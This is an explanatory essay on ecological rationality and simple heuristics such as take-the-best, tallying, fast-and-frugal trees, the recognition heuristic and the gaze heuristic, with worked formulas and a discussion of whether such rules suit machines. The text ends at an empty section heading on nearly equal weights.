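# Ecological rationality and simple heuristics in artificial agents

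## What ecological rationality claims

Ecological rationality is the degree to which a decision rule achieves its goal because it fits the structure of the environment in which an agent uses it. The term comes from psychology. Psychologists who study ecological rationality judge decisions by their results in a particular setting, whereas many economists and statisticians have long judged them by whether the decision maker's beliefs and preferences are consistent with one another. In the psychologists' view, a very simple rule that ignores most of the available information can be right in one environment and bad in another, so studying the rule alone can't show whether it is a good one. Most of their research concerns people. Some also think that engineers should build such rules into machines, but that claim needs a separate argument.

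### Simon's scissors

The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, an economist, psychologist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled a puzzle from 1934 and 1935, when he was studying how Milwaukee ran its playgrounds. The school board and the city's public works department managed them together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the objectives, yet they fought continually over how to divide the money between physical upkeep and play supervision. According to Simon's economics books, they should have moved money from one use to the other until the last dollar earned the same return in both. They couldn't, because nobody could measure what a dollar of supervision produced, and because one manager saw a playground as a green space in a grey city while the other saw it as a place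 where children played with adult help.

Simon listed what the classical model of rational choice requires. The decision maker must know every alternative, know or be able to compute the consequences of each, be certain how he values those consequences now and later, and be able to compare them all on one scale of utility, the economist's measure of how much an outcome is worth to someone. Simon used the term bounded rationality for rational behaviour under the limits that real agents have. He proposed replacing maximising with satisficing, which means looking through the options and taking the first that reaches an aspiration level. That level rises where good options are plentiful and falls where they are scarce.

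Ecological rationality explains behaviour by the structure of the environment as well as the limits of the mind. Simon (1990), in *Invariants of Human Behavior*, compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors. One blade is the structure of the task and the other is the computational capacity of the agent, and both are needed to explain the behaviour. In his chapter *The Psychology of Thinking*, he used an ant to make a similar point. The ant's behaviour looks complicated, but Simon hypothesised that the ant is simple and that most of the complexity comes from the surroundings it crosses.

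The boundary between an agent and its environment is partly a matter of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes Simon's 1955 warning that some of "the environment" may lie inside the organism's skin. An animal's top speed limits its options just as a river does, and the limits of its memory may limit them too.

### The programme and its vocabulary

In the 1990s the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer turned Simon's suggestion into a research programme, together with Peter Todd and the Adaptive Behavior and Cognition (ABC) Research Group at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Their founding book, *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*, came out in 1999. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) explains why he wanted a new name. Economists had come to use "bounded rationality" for optimisation under constraints, and psychologists who studied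 bias had come to use it for irrationality. He thought Simon had meant neither. In *Human and Artificial Decision Making*, Katsikopoulos (2024) credits the group with doing the testing that Simon had not, since Simon sketched satisficing but never used data to check how well it worked.

Katsikopoulos describes checkpoints that NATO set up in Afghanistan between 2004 and 2009, where soldiers had to decide whether an approaching car was friend or foe. The criterion is the unobserved fact that the decision is about, in this case whether the car is friend or foe. A cue is an attribute that helps to infer the criterion, such as whether the driver slows down on command or whether intelligence reports make the car suspicious. In machine learning, a cue is called a feature. A heuristic is a rule that deliberately ignores part of the available information. The soldiers seem to have used a heuristic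 with a single cue, treating a car as a friend if it complied and as a foe if it did not. Such a rule is fast because it needs little computation, and frugal because it needs few pieces of information.

The environment is the range of situations in which the rule is used, including how cues relate to the criterion in those situations. The leaked military reports that Katsikopoulos and a colleague analysed included seven suicide attacks and 1,053 civilian incidents, so the rarity of real attackers was a large part of this environment's structure. The adaptive toolbox is the set of heuristics an agent can choose from, along with the parts from which it can build new ones.

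Computer scientists and psychologists use the word "heuristic" differently. In computer science, as Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023) point out in *Ecological rationality and economics*, it usually means an algorithm that finds an approximately optimal solution within reasonable bounds, though the algorithm may still require a great deal of computation. In psychology, the word refers to the simplicity of the process. Psychologists disagree about whether a simple process can only approximate something better or can sometimes beat it.

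Heuristics are usually defended on the grounds that they trade some accuracy for less effort. That defence is enough for resource rationality, the view that a good strategy makes the best use of limited computation once the effort of computing is counted. Gigerenzer's group goes further, arguing that in many real environments a heuristic can take less effort and also be more accurate, which they call a less-is-more effect. Showing that a heuristic saves effort does not show that it is more accurate.

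### Risk, uncertainty and the missing optimum

The case for taking such rules seriously rests partly on a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. Under risk, the decision maker knows all possible outcomes and their probabilities, as in a lottery or at the roulette table. "Optimal" then has an exact meaning. If a gamble P gives outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ that add up to one, and u(x) is the utility of an outcome, its expected utility is

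V(P) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

and the best choice is the gamble with the highest V. Suppose for simplicity that utility equals money. An even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = €5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the value drops to zero, and a maximiser takes the first gamble.

All of this needs a complete list of outcomes. Under uncertainty, in Gigerenzer's sense, nobody has one. A firm launching a new product or a government planning a war cannot know everything that might happen. Without a full set of outcomes over which the probabilities sum to one, the option with the highest V is best only given the outcomes someone listed. One of the options may turn out best, but no calculation can identify it beforehand. Leonard Savage, the statistician who supplied the axioms for expected utility with subjective probabilities, thought it would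 be "ridiculous" to apply his theory outside what he called small worlds, where the agent knows every possible state and consequence.

The economist Milton Friedman rejected the distinction, arguing that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Gigerenzer replies that Friedman confused uncertainty with ambiguity, a lesser problem in which the probabilities are unknown. A slot machine with undisclosed odds is ambiguous, and a player can guess the odds and revise the guess. Events that nobody thought to list are harder to handle. One can assign a probability to "anything else", but it is unclear what utility to give it.

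A problem can also be well defined but too large to solve. A traveller who wants the shortest round trip through n towns has (n − 1)!/2 routes to choose from. Ten towns give 181,440 routes, and 61 towns give more routes than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Good algorithms avoid checking most of the routes, but no known algorithm is guaranteed to be fast on every large map. Computer scientists call such problems intractable.

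Simon saw two ways to handle a problem whose optimum can't be computed. One is to simplify the problem until the optimum becomes computable, and the other is to keep the problem realistic and look for a solution that is good enough. He had tried the first approach himself, working with three colleagues on how a factory should set production and employment when demand fluctuates. They assumed that all the cost functions were quadratic, which makes the optimal rule linear and means it needs only the expected value of future sales, not their full distribution. Simon acknowledged that the rule is optimal for the simplified factory and at best satisfactory for the real one. He also held that neither approach is better in general.

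If nobody can know the optimal answer, heuristics can't be dismissed on the grounds that they must by definition fall short of it. But a heuristic doesn't necessarily beat a complicated rival that also falls short, so this does not justify a blanket preference for simple rules. Researchers have to compare the two, which they can do without knowing the optimum by fitting each rule to some of the data and scoring it on the rest. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos describe this as the programme's preferred test. However, Gigerenzer (2023), in *Psychological AI*, counts only forecasts for a new population or a changed future as real prediction under uncertainty, and writes that repeated sampling from one population creates a small world. By his standard, the preferred kind of test takes place in less uncertain conditions than those that motivate the programme.

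### The quarrel with heuristics-and-biases research

Most people who know the word "heuristic" know it from a research programme that rivals ecological rationality. From the early 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented mental shortcuts and the systematic errors, or biases, they cause. They judged reasoning by its consistency, so preferences should obey axioms such as transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C), and beliefs should obey the laws of probability. In one of their problems, 85% of a city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was Blue. The witness would correctly report a Blue cab in 0.15 × 0.8 = 12% of cases and wrongly report one in 0.85 × 0.2 = 17%, so the probability that the cab was Blue is 12/29, or about 0.41. People typically answered 0.8, and Kahneman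 and Tversky concluded that people neglect base rates, such as the share of cabs that are Blue.

Gigerenzer objects both to the experiments and to the standard they use to judge people. In a similar problem, participants read a sketch of a man and judged whether he was an engineer or a lawyer. The instructions said that the sketch was drawn at random from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, but the experimenters had made the sketch up. When Gigerenzer and two colleagues let people draw from a real urn, the neglect of these base rates largely disappeared. He also doubts that inconsistency does much harm. The standard argument for transitivity predicts that people with intransitive preferences will lose money. With two other colleagues, he found more than 100 studies that reported such preferences, but none with evidence that anyone lost money through them. This evidence is weaker than he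 suggests, since few researchers may have looked for such losses.

Kahneman and Tversky maintained in 1996 that their disagreement with Gigerenzer was merely terminological, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An outside commentator writes in Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart* that it often looks more like a difference in framing than in substance. Gigerenzer, who acknowledges being a party to the dispute, insists that the two sides disagree about what counts as good reasoning. He seems to be right, because whether 0.8 is a mistake depends on the norm one applies to the witness's report.

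For machines, a more important difference is that the ABC group wrote its heuristics as step-by-step procedures, which a programmer can run. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos, economists who side with Gigerenzer, complain that Kahneman and Tversky's key concepts, such as "availability" and "representativeness", were hardly more than labels.

### Three claims

Writers on the subject often conflate the claims that people use fast-and-frugal heuristics, that it is rational to use them where they fit the environment, and that engineers should build them into machines. Katsikopoulos, for instance, states the programme's main thesis for "intelligent people, and machines" together. The question here is whether engineers should build heuristics into machines, and evidence that people use them does not establish that they should.

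The checkpoint case shows that people can rely on a simple rule that performs badly. The soldiers' one-cue rule accounted for 1,020 of the 1,053 civilian incidents, which is strong evidence that they were using it, but 204 people were injured or killed in those incidents. Katsikopoulos and his colleague then consulted military experts and combined the compliance cue with others in a fast-and-frugal tree, a short series of questions, each of which can lead directly to a decision. Using the same records, they estimate that the tree would have cut the casualties to 78. The estimate is retrospective, and seven attacks are too few to judge reliably how many attackers the tree would let through. Still, the soldiers' rule would be a poor choice for a machine, and the better rule came from deliberate design.

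Simon's scissors help to explain why findings about people's heuristics don't automatically apply to machines. A heuristic that suits a person suits both a particular environment and a mind with a small working memory and slow arithmetic, and a computer has different abilities. The saving in effort may matter little, because a computer adds up fifty cues as easily as two, or it may matter a great deal, because the device must answer within milliseconds or pay for each piece of information. Accuracy carries over better. If a one-cue rule predicts better than a regression when both have learned from the same thirty cases, it does so whether a person or a machine runs it. But a machine may have thirty million cases, and the comparison must then be repeated because the result may not hold.

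### From the Logic Theorist to "psychological AI"

Simon turned to machines early. When he and his colleague Allen Newell tested their first AI program, the Logic Theorist, Simon's wife, children and graduate students acted as the computer, each carrying out a subroutine. According to Gigerenzer, the plan was to make computers intelligent by finding the heuristics that human experts use and writing them down formally. Simon and his students asked chess masters to think aloud while they played. In 1958 he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years.

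In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov almost forty years later, in 1997. Chess masters do use heuristics, but Deep Blue did not win by copying them, and it owed almost nothing to research on them. Joe Hoane, one of its programmers, said that it played by "sheer speed of calculation". It did use some human knowledge, because chess experts had tuned the way it evaluated positions, but AlphaGo Zero, a later system for the game of Go, was built without such tuning.

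Gigerenzer argues that Simon overlooked what Gigerenzer calls the stable-world principle, which holds that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data. For problems that are ill-defined or liable to change, he wants to revive Simon's plan under the name "psychological AI". By this he means using psychological principles to design an algorithm, as opposed to noticing afterwards that an algorithm resembles the mind. Restricting the plan to these problems is sensible, but chess is an awkward case because Gigerenzer also cites it as a standard example of intractability, one of the two conditions under which he says optimisation fails and heuristics are needed. Deep Blue did not compute the optimum, but it won by searching much further than a person can, so intractability alone does not give simple rules an advantage.

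He supports the proposal with two cases, which he calls an existence proof. One is a rule that forecasts doctor visits for flu from the most recent week's figure alone. The other is a rule that predicts which defendants will fail to appear in court. Its developers started with 64 features for each defendant and kept two, age and the number of earlier failures to appear, each scored in small whole numbers. The resulting rule performed as well as complex models that used all 64. An existence proof shows that something is possible but not how often it happens.

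In the court case, a standard statistical procedure picked the features and estimated their weights. Psychology's contribution was to round the weights, by analogy with how people remember round numbers better than exact ones. Katsikopoulos notes that one can arrive at a simple model either by observing how people decide or by setting an optimiser to favour models with few parameters. An engineer could therefore accept that simple rules often do well and still see no reason to look for them in human psychology.

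## How simple heuristics search, stop and decide

Gigerenzer's group divides each of its heuristics into three rules. The search rule sets where the agent looks for information and in what order, the stopping rule sets when it stops looking, and the decision rule turns what it has found into a choice. Search and stopping rules hardly matter in multiple regression, which estimates the criterion from a weighted sum of all available cues. In most heuristics they matter a great deal because they determine which information the agent ignores.

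### Five heuristics written out

In most of the research, an agent infers which of two objects has the higher value on a criterion. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, asked which of two German cities has more inhabitants. One of their cues was whether a city has a football team in the top national league, coded 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. By convention, binary cues are coded so that 1 points to the higher criterion value.

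Single-cue choice, take-the-best and tallying are rules for comparing options. A fast-and-frugal tree classifies one object at a time, and satisficing chooses from options that appear one after another.

| Heuristic | Search | Stop | Decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-cue choice | Look up the one cue that did best on past cases | After that cue | Choose the object with the higher value; guess if they tie |
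| Take-the-best | Look up cues one at a time, from the highest validity down | At the first cue on which the objects differ | Choose the object this cue favours; guess if no cue differs |
| Tallying | Look up all the cues, in any order | After the last cue | Choose the object that more cues favour; guess if they tie |
| Fast-and-frugal tree | Ask about the object's cues in a fixed order | At the first answer that leads to an exit | Put the object in the class at that exit |
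| Satisficing | Inspect options in the order they turn up | At the first option that meets the aspiration level | Take that option |

Single-cue choice and take-the-best may start with different cues. In *Learning From Small Samples*, Şimşek and Buckmann have single-cue choice use the cue with the highest accuracy in a set of training cases, and guess when the two objects tie on it. Take-the-best orders cues by validity, which is accuracy on only the pairs where the objects differ on the cue. Suppose one cue has a validity of 95% but distinguishes the objects in only a tenth of all pairs. With guesses on the other pairs, it gets 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 54.5% right. A cue with a validity of 70% that distinguishes the objects in half of the pairs gets 60% right, so single-cue choice would use it. Take-the-best would start with the 95% cue and lose little, because it can move on to another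 cue when the objects tie.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein designed take-the-best for inferences from memory, where people often don't know a cue value. In their version, a cue distinguishes two cities if its value is positive for one and negative or unknown for the other. If one value is negative and the other unknown, the search continues. They liken the stopping rule to satisficing, with cues in place of options.

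If a satisficer with an aspiration level of 80 searches options worth 62, 75, 83 and 91 in that order, it takes the 83 and never sees the 91. With a level of 95, it would reject all four unless it lowered that level as the search continued.

An agent can use tallying to classify objects as well as to compare them. It puts an object in a class if at least k of the object's n cues are positive. Gigerenzer (2022) gives the example of the "keys" model for forecasting elections, which predicts a win when at least 8 of 13 cues are positive.

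Take-the-best and tallying can lead to different choices from the same cues. For example, suppose four binary cues, in order of validity, have the values (1, 0, 0, 1) for object A and (0, 1, 1, 1) for object B. Take-the-best looks up the two values of the first cue, finds 1 for A and 0 for B, stops and chooses A. Tallying looks up all eight values, counts two positive values for A and three for B, and chooses B. The algorithms alone don't determine which choice is right, because that depends on how much weight each cue deserves in the environment.

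Take-the-best is a non-compensatory rule, meaning that later cues cannot reverse a decision made on an earlier one. If A beats B on the first cue that differs, the rule chooses A even if B wins on every later cue. Goldstein and Gigerenzer point out in *Models of Ecological Rationality* that people compare numbers in the same way. The first digit is enough to show that 5,100 is larger than 4,999, whatever the later digits are. But later cues, unlike later digits, can together outweigh an earlier one. The decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa called rules of this kind "naively simple" and expected them to fail most tests of reasonableness. Gigerenzer and Goldstein noted that Keeney and Raiffa had reported no such test, and ran one themselves.

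In the example, take-the-best looks up less information than tallying when it decides, but it needs more preparation. Before it can run, someone has to work out the validity of every cue from cases in which the criterion is known. Tallying needs only the direction of each cue, that is, whether a high cue value suggests a high or a low criterion value.

### Exits in a fast-and-frugal tree

A fast-and-frugal tree sorts an object into one of two classes, such as friend or foe at the Afghan checkpoints. Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer (2011), in *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees*, define it as a decision tree with m cues and m + 1 exits, one at each cue except the last, which has two. At least one answer to each question therefore leads directly to a decision. A full tree for the same cues has 2^m exits, one for each possible combination of answers, and reaches a decision only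 after every question has been answered.

Paramedics use such a tree, called START, to separate injured people who need treatment immediately from those who can wait. The New York emergency services used it on 11 September 2001. In a simplified version, the paramedic first asks whether the person can walk, and anyone who can walk waits. A person who can't walk needs immediate treatment if he isn't breathing. If he is breathing, the paramedic checks his breathing rate, then his circulation, and finally whether he can follow simple commands. A bad result on any of these checks means immediate treatment, and someone who passes them all can wait. The tree has five questions and six exits, while a full tree with the same questions would have 32 exits.

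The class to which each exit leads determines what kind of error the tree tends to make. A miss is a dangerous case classified as harmless, and a false alarm is a harmless case classified as dangerous. Luan and colleagues use a tree for sending patients with severe chest pain to either the coronary care unit or a regular bed to show how the two errors trade off. Its cues are, in order, a particular change in the electrocardiogram, whether chest pain is the main complaint, and whether the patient has any of five other warning signs. With the cues in this order, there are four possible trees, which differ in where their first two exits lead.

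| First exit leads to | Second exit leads to | The patient goes to the unit if | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Unit | at least one cue is positive | −1.47 |
| Unit | Bed | the first cue is positive, or both the others are | −0.88 |
| Bed | Unit | the first cue is positive and so is at least one other | −0.31 |
| Bed | Bed | all three cues are positive | 0.37 |

Each tree sends to the unit every patient whom the tree in the row below would send, and possibly more. Because of how the exits are arranged, moving up the table can never add misses or remove false alarms, whatever the patients are like. The last column gives a standard measure of bias, which Luan and colleagues calculated from the records of 89 patients. Negative numbers mean a readiness to raise the alarm. The doctors used the tree whose first exit leads to the unit and whose second leads to a regular bed. In those records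 it missed no one who needed the unit, so the still more cautious tree could only add false alarms.

When two longer trees use the same cues in the same order, the first exit at which they differ determines which raises more alarms. With five cues, for example, a tree that raises the alarm at its first exit and gives the all-clear at the next three will raise at least as many alarms as a tree with those four exits reversed. A designer can therefore trade misses against false alarms by changing only the exits. However, three cues in a fixed order allow only four settings and five cues only 16, whereas a statistical model that gives each case a score can have its threshold at any point.

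The order of the cues doesn't change a fast-and-frugal tree's decisions if every exit before the last cue leads to the same class. Such a tree tests either whether any cue is positive or whether all of them are, so the order affects only how many cues the agent has to check. These two kinds of tree make the same decisions as tallying with a threshold of one cue or of all cues, respectively. Tallying can also require two positive cues out of three, which a fast-and-frugal tree can't do.

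### The recognition heuristic

The original version of take-the-best checks recognition before any cue. If the agent recognises only one of the two objects, it infers that the recognised one has the higher value and stops searching. This step is a heuristic in its own right, called the recognition heuristic. When Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants, about two thirds of the Americans correctly said San Diego. So did all of the Germans, about half of whom had never heard of San Antonio. The sample is too small to prove much, but the explanation is plausible. Newspapers and conversations mention large cities more often than small ones, so not having heard of a city is evidence that it is small. The heuristic is useless where recognition is unrelated to the criterion.

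Goldstein and Gigerenzer worked out when such ignorance helps. Suppose a test consists of all pairs that can be formed from N cities, and that a person recognises n of them. The test has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and they fall into three groups:

- In n(N − n) pairs the person recognises exactly one city and uses the recognition heuristic. The share of correct answers here is the recognition validity, α.
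- In n(n − 1)/2 pairs he recognises both and has to use whatever else he knows. The share of correct answers here is the knowledge validity, β.
- In (N − n)(N − n − 1)/2 pairs he recognises neither and guesses, which is right half of the time.

The expected share of correct answers is therefore

f(n) = [α·n(N − n) + β·n(n − 1)/2 + ½·(N − n)(N − n − 1)/2] ÷ [N(N − 1)/2]

Suppose people judge which city is larger in every possible pair from a set of N = 100. When they recognise only one city, the recognition heuristic is right with probability α = 0.8. When they recognise both, their knowledge gives the right answer with probability β = 0.6, and when they recognise neither, they guess. Someone who recognises 50 cities faces 2,500 pairs with one recognised city, 1,225 with two and 1,225 with none, and can expect 2,000 + 735 + 612.5 correct answers out of 4,950, or about 68%. Someone who recognises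 all 100 cities can never use the recognition heuristic and can expect 60%, and someone who recognises none can expect 50%. The highest expected score, just over 68%, comes from recognising 60 cities.

A person who recognises 99 of the 100 cities decides the 99 pairs that contain the unknown city by recognition, with an accuracy of α. Once he learns the last name, he has to decide the same pairs from other knowledge, with an accuracy of β. If α is greater than β, learning the name makes his choices less accurate. This less-is-more effect is separate from the effort that the heuristic saves.

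The derivation treats α and β as constants, and the main objection is that in reality both change as n grows. The effect still holds if α does not fall and β does not rise. Pachur (2010), in *Recognition-based inference*, compared ten data sets in which α was on average greater than β. In nine of them, people who recognised more objects also tended to choose better between the objects they recognised, so β rose with n. His simulations showed that a rising β can eliminate the effect, while a falling α reduces it much less. The effect is small even with constant values. If α is 0.8 and β is 0.7, recognising the best number of objects gives accuracy only 2.6 percentage points higher than recognising all of them.

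Smithson (2010), in *When less is more in the recognition heuristic*, goes further and argues that comparing α with β is the wrong test, because both depend on which objects the person happens to have learned first. In one example, a person who recognises six of ten objects, with α = 0.67 and β = 0.6, gets 62% of all pairs right. Once he recognises all ten, he gets 78% right, because his knowledge was worse for the six objects he learned first than for the whole set. Smithson also constructs the opposite case, in which a person gets more pairs right when he recognises only some of the objects, even though α is smaller than β.

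Goldstein and Gigerenzer anticipated this problem and ran a simulation in which the validities could vary. A program learned the names of 83 German cities, starting with those that most of 67 students in Chicago recognised, and after each new name it was tested on all possible pairs. When it knew only names, its accuracy rose and then fell. In another run it also learned whether each city had once hosted an exposition, and its accuracy still fell once it recognised more than 58 cities. With two cues, it was less accurate when it recognised all 83 cities than when it recognised 23. With all nine cues, the accuracy curve was nearly flat, though accuracy was still lower with all 83 cities than at 24 other points on the curve. The simulation shows that the effect does not need constant validities. It covers one set of cities learned in one order, so it can't show how often the effect occurs.

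An experiment by Lee (2015), in *Evidence for and against a simple interpretation of the less-is-more effect*, suggests that the effect is hard to find in people. Lee had 225 students compare cities in four countries and mark the ones they recognised. When students recognised only one city in a pair and chose it, they were right 74% of the time, against 64% when they recognised both. Given these rates, the formula predicts that students who recognised a middling number of cities would do best. They didn't, and the data favoured, by at least 15 to 1, a slow, steady rise in accuracy over a rise and fall.

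Lee found that this happened because α was around 90% for students who recognised very few or nearly all of the cities, but only 60% to 70% for those in between. People who know only a few cities know the biggest, and people who know nearly all of them have missed only the smallest. People in between can use the heuristic most often, but their recognition follows size less closely. Most of the students with high recognition rates were judging American cities, so the test is less clean than if everyone had judged the same cities.

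Katsikopoulos (2010), in *The less-is-more effect*, predicts that the effect is frequent but small on average, and the average effect does look small. This gives an engineer only a weak reason to limit what a machine knows. A program with a complete list of cities recognises all of them, so it can't use the recognition heuristic. It could instead count how often each name occurs in newspapers and treat the count as an ordinary cue, which would keep the information in recognition without requiring the program to be ignorant of any cities.

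### Catching a ball without predicting its path

The heuristics above each end in a single choice, but the gaze heuristic, which describes how people catch a ball, guides an action from moment to moment. Once the ball is high in the air, the player fixes his eyes on it, starts running, and adjusts his speed so that the angle of his gaze above the horizontal stays constant. He does this without estimating the ball's speed, angle or spin, allowing for the wind, or computing where the ball will land.

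Simple geometry explains why this works. Let h be the height of the ball above the player's eyes, d his horizontal distance from the point directly below it, and θ the angle of gaze. Then tan θ = h/d, so

d = h / tan θ

If θ stays constant, the player's horizontal distance d from the ball shrinks in proportion to the ball's height h above eye level, and both reach zero together. At 45°, he should be 20 metres away when the ball is 20 metres up, and 5 metres away when it is 5 metres up. He doesn't need to measure wind or spin, because any effect that matters changes the angle. When he is running towards the ball, he should speed up if the angle falls and slow down if it rises. This form of the rule works only while the ball is descending, because he would have to back away from a climbing ball to keep θ constant.

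People often run in an arc when catching a ball. Exploring Economics, an online teaching platform, remarks that a researcher who saw solving the equations for the ball's flight as the ideal might call this an "arc bias", and that nudging players to run in a straight line would only make them worse at catching. That is fair as long as players can't predict where the ball will land. If they could, the straight line would be shorter, and they might reach balls they would otherwise miss.

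Pilots use a similar cue to judge whether they can glide to a runway. In January 2009 a passenger plane lost thrust in both engines when it hit a flock of geese soon after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York. As Şimşek and Buckmann recount, the co-pilot, Jeffrey Skiles, later explained that pilots watch whether their destination stays still in the windshield. If it rises, the plane will come down short of it, and if it sinks, the plane will fly past. The crew concluded that they couldn't get back to LaGuardia and landed on the Hudson River. They used the cue to decide whether to attempt the return, whereas a fielder uses his angle to steer.

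A robot that used the gaze heuristic would need a camera that can pick out the ball and keep it in view. It would also need a sense of the horizontal, for example from a sensor that detects gravity, because the camera's tilting as the robot runs would otherwise change the measured angle of gaze. It would have to measure the angle often enough to notice whether it is rising or falling, and track the ball's movement to the left or right, since few balls come straight at the catcher. One camera would be enough because the robot would not need to know the distance to the ball. It also would not need to measure wind or spin, or have a model of flight. It would still have to run fast enough to reach the ball. If the angle keeps falling while the robot runs at full speed, the ball will land in front of it, and the robot can detect this only once it is running.

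## Which environments make a simple rule accurate

Given the objects A and B introduced earlier, with binary cue values (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 1), take-the-best chooses A and tallying chooses B. For comparisons like this one, researchers have worked out exact conditions under which a simple rule makes the same choice as a rule that uses every cue. Their reference is the linear rule, which estimates the criterion as a weighted sum of the cues:

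ŷ = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Write Δᵢ for A's value on cue i minus B's value. The estimates for the two objects then differ by

ŷ(A) − ŷ(B) = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₖΔₖ

and the linear rule chooses A if this sum is positive, B if it is negative, and guesses if it is zero. As the computer scientist Özgür Şimşek (2013) points out in *Linear decision rule as aspiration for simple decision heuristics*, a comparison needs only part of the linear rule. The intercept w₀ cancels, and doubling every weight changes no choice. Many different sets of weights therefore lead to the same choices, so a rule that knows much less about the weights may make those choices too. With cues coded as before, all the weights are positive.

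The linear rule is only a benchmark, and it can be wrong. A heuristic that always agrees with it is equally accurate and saves some effort. To be more accurate, the heuristic has to disagree with the linear rule on some pairs and be right on most of those. This can happen when the linear rule's weights are estimated from a small sample.

### Weights that fall steeply

Weights are noncompensatory if each one is larger than the sum of all the weights after it:

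wᵢ > wᵢ₊₁ + wᵢ₊₂ + … + wₖ for every i from 1 to k − 1

If the cues are binary and the weights are noncompensatory, take-the-best decides exactly as the linear rule does, provided it checks the cues in order of weight. To see why, suppose that the objects first differ on cue i, where A has a 1 and B has a 0. Earlier cues add nothing to the sum, because the objects are equal on them. Cue i adds wᵢ, and each later cue j subtracts at most wⱼ. So

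ŷ(A) − ŷ(B) ≥ wᵢ − (wᵢ₊₁ + … + wₖ) > 0

and the later cues can't reverse the choice. Hogarth and Karelaia (2003), in *"Take-the-Best" and other simple strategies*, credit the result to Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage.

The weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 are noncompensatory. With them, A scores 8 + 1 = 9 and B scores 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so take-the-best correctly chooses A. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, A scores 5 and B scores 6, so tallying correctly chooses B. The objects and the cue order are the same in both environments.

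The condition is demanding, since with ten cues the first weight has to be more than 256 times the last. It also depends on the cues being binary. Suppose the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1 but the cues can take any value between 0 and 1. If A leads by 0.1 on the first cue and trails by 0.5 on the second, the first cue adds 0.8 to A's side and the second takes away 2.

Breaking the condition usually lowers accuracy only a little, however. Hogarth and Karelaia checked every comparison that three binary cues allow. The eight possible objects, from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 0, 0), form 28 pairs. If the first weight is smaller than the other two together, take-the-best still gets 27 of the 28 pairs right, or 96%. Its only mistake is on (1, 0, 0) against (0, 1, 1). It makes the same mistake on A and B, which have the same value on their fourth cue.

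### Dominance and cumulative dominance

One object dominates another if it is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. Any linear rule with positive weights chooses the dominant object, because no weighted cue difference favors the other object and at least one favors the dominant one. Tallying chooses it too, and so does take-the-best with its cues in any order. When one object dominates, knowing only the direction of each cue is therefore enough to make the same choice as any of these linear rules.

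In the three-cue case, 19 of the 28 pairs involve dominance, but dominance quickly becomes rare as the number of cues grows. If two objects have k independent binary cues, each as likely to be 1 as 0, the chance that one dominates the other or that the two are identical is 2·(3/4)ᵏ − (1/2)ᵏ, which is 72% for three cues and 11% for ten. Baucells, Carrasco and Hogarth (2005), in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-attribute Choice*, concluded from calculations of this kind that dominance can't explain why take-the-best does so well, and looked for a weaker condition.

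One condition that makes a simple rule accurate is cumulative dominance. An object cumulatively dominates another if, as their cue values are added one at a time from the largest weight to the smallest, its running total is never behind and is ahead at least once. Şimşek illustrates this with piles of coins. One pile has six one-dollar coins, four fifty-cent coins and two ten-cent coins, and another has three, five and one. The first pile does not dominate the second, which has more fifty-cent coins. But its running totals are 6, 10 and 12, against 3, 8 and 9, so it must be worth more, and knowing the order of the coins' values is enough to tell.

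The proof rearranges the linear rule's sum. Let Sᵢ = Δ₁ + … + Δᵢ be A's lead in the running totals after cue i. Then

w₁Δ₁ + … + wₖΔₖ = (w₁ − w₂)S₁ + (w₂ − w₃)S₂ + … + (wₖ₋₁ − wₖ)Sₖ₋₁ + wₖSₖ

Because the weights never increase, every bracket is zero or positive. If no Sᵢ is negative, the sum can't be negative, whatever the exact weights. Baucells and colleagues also give the converse. If A scores at least as well as B under every set of non-increasing weights, it must do so when the first r cues share the weight equally and the rest get none. A's running total is therefore at least as high as B's after cue r, for every r up to k. So cumulative dominance holds for exactly those pairs in which the order of the weights is enough to settle the choice.

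Objects A and B fail the test. A's running totals are 1, 1, 1 and 2, and B's are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so A is ahead after one cue and behind after three. This is why different sets of decreasing weights could favour different objects.

When one object cumulatively dominates the other, take-the-best chooses it if the cues are in order of weight, because the first cue on which the objects differ must favor that object. Tallying compares only the final totals, so it either makes the same choice or finds a tie. With two objects and ten independent binary cues, as before, the chance that one object cumulatively dominates the other is about 67%, compared with 11% for simple dominance.

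Choosing the best object gets harder at first as the number of objects rises above two, because an added object may be better than the current best on some cues and worse on others. With enough objects the choice becomes easy again, since one of them will probably be positive on every cue. Katsikopoulos (2013), in *Why Do Simple Heuristics Perform Well in Choices with Binary Attributes?*, found this U-shape in the performance of a version of take-the-best for many options.

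### Weights that are nearly equal

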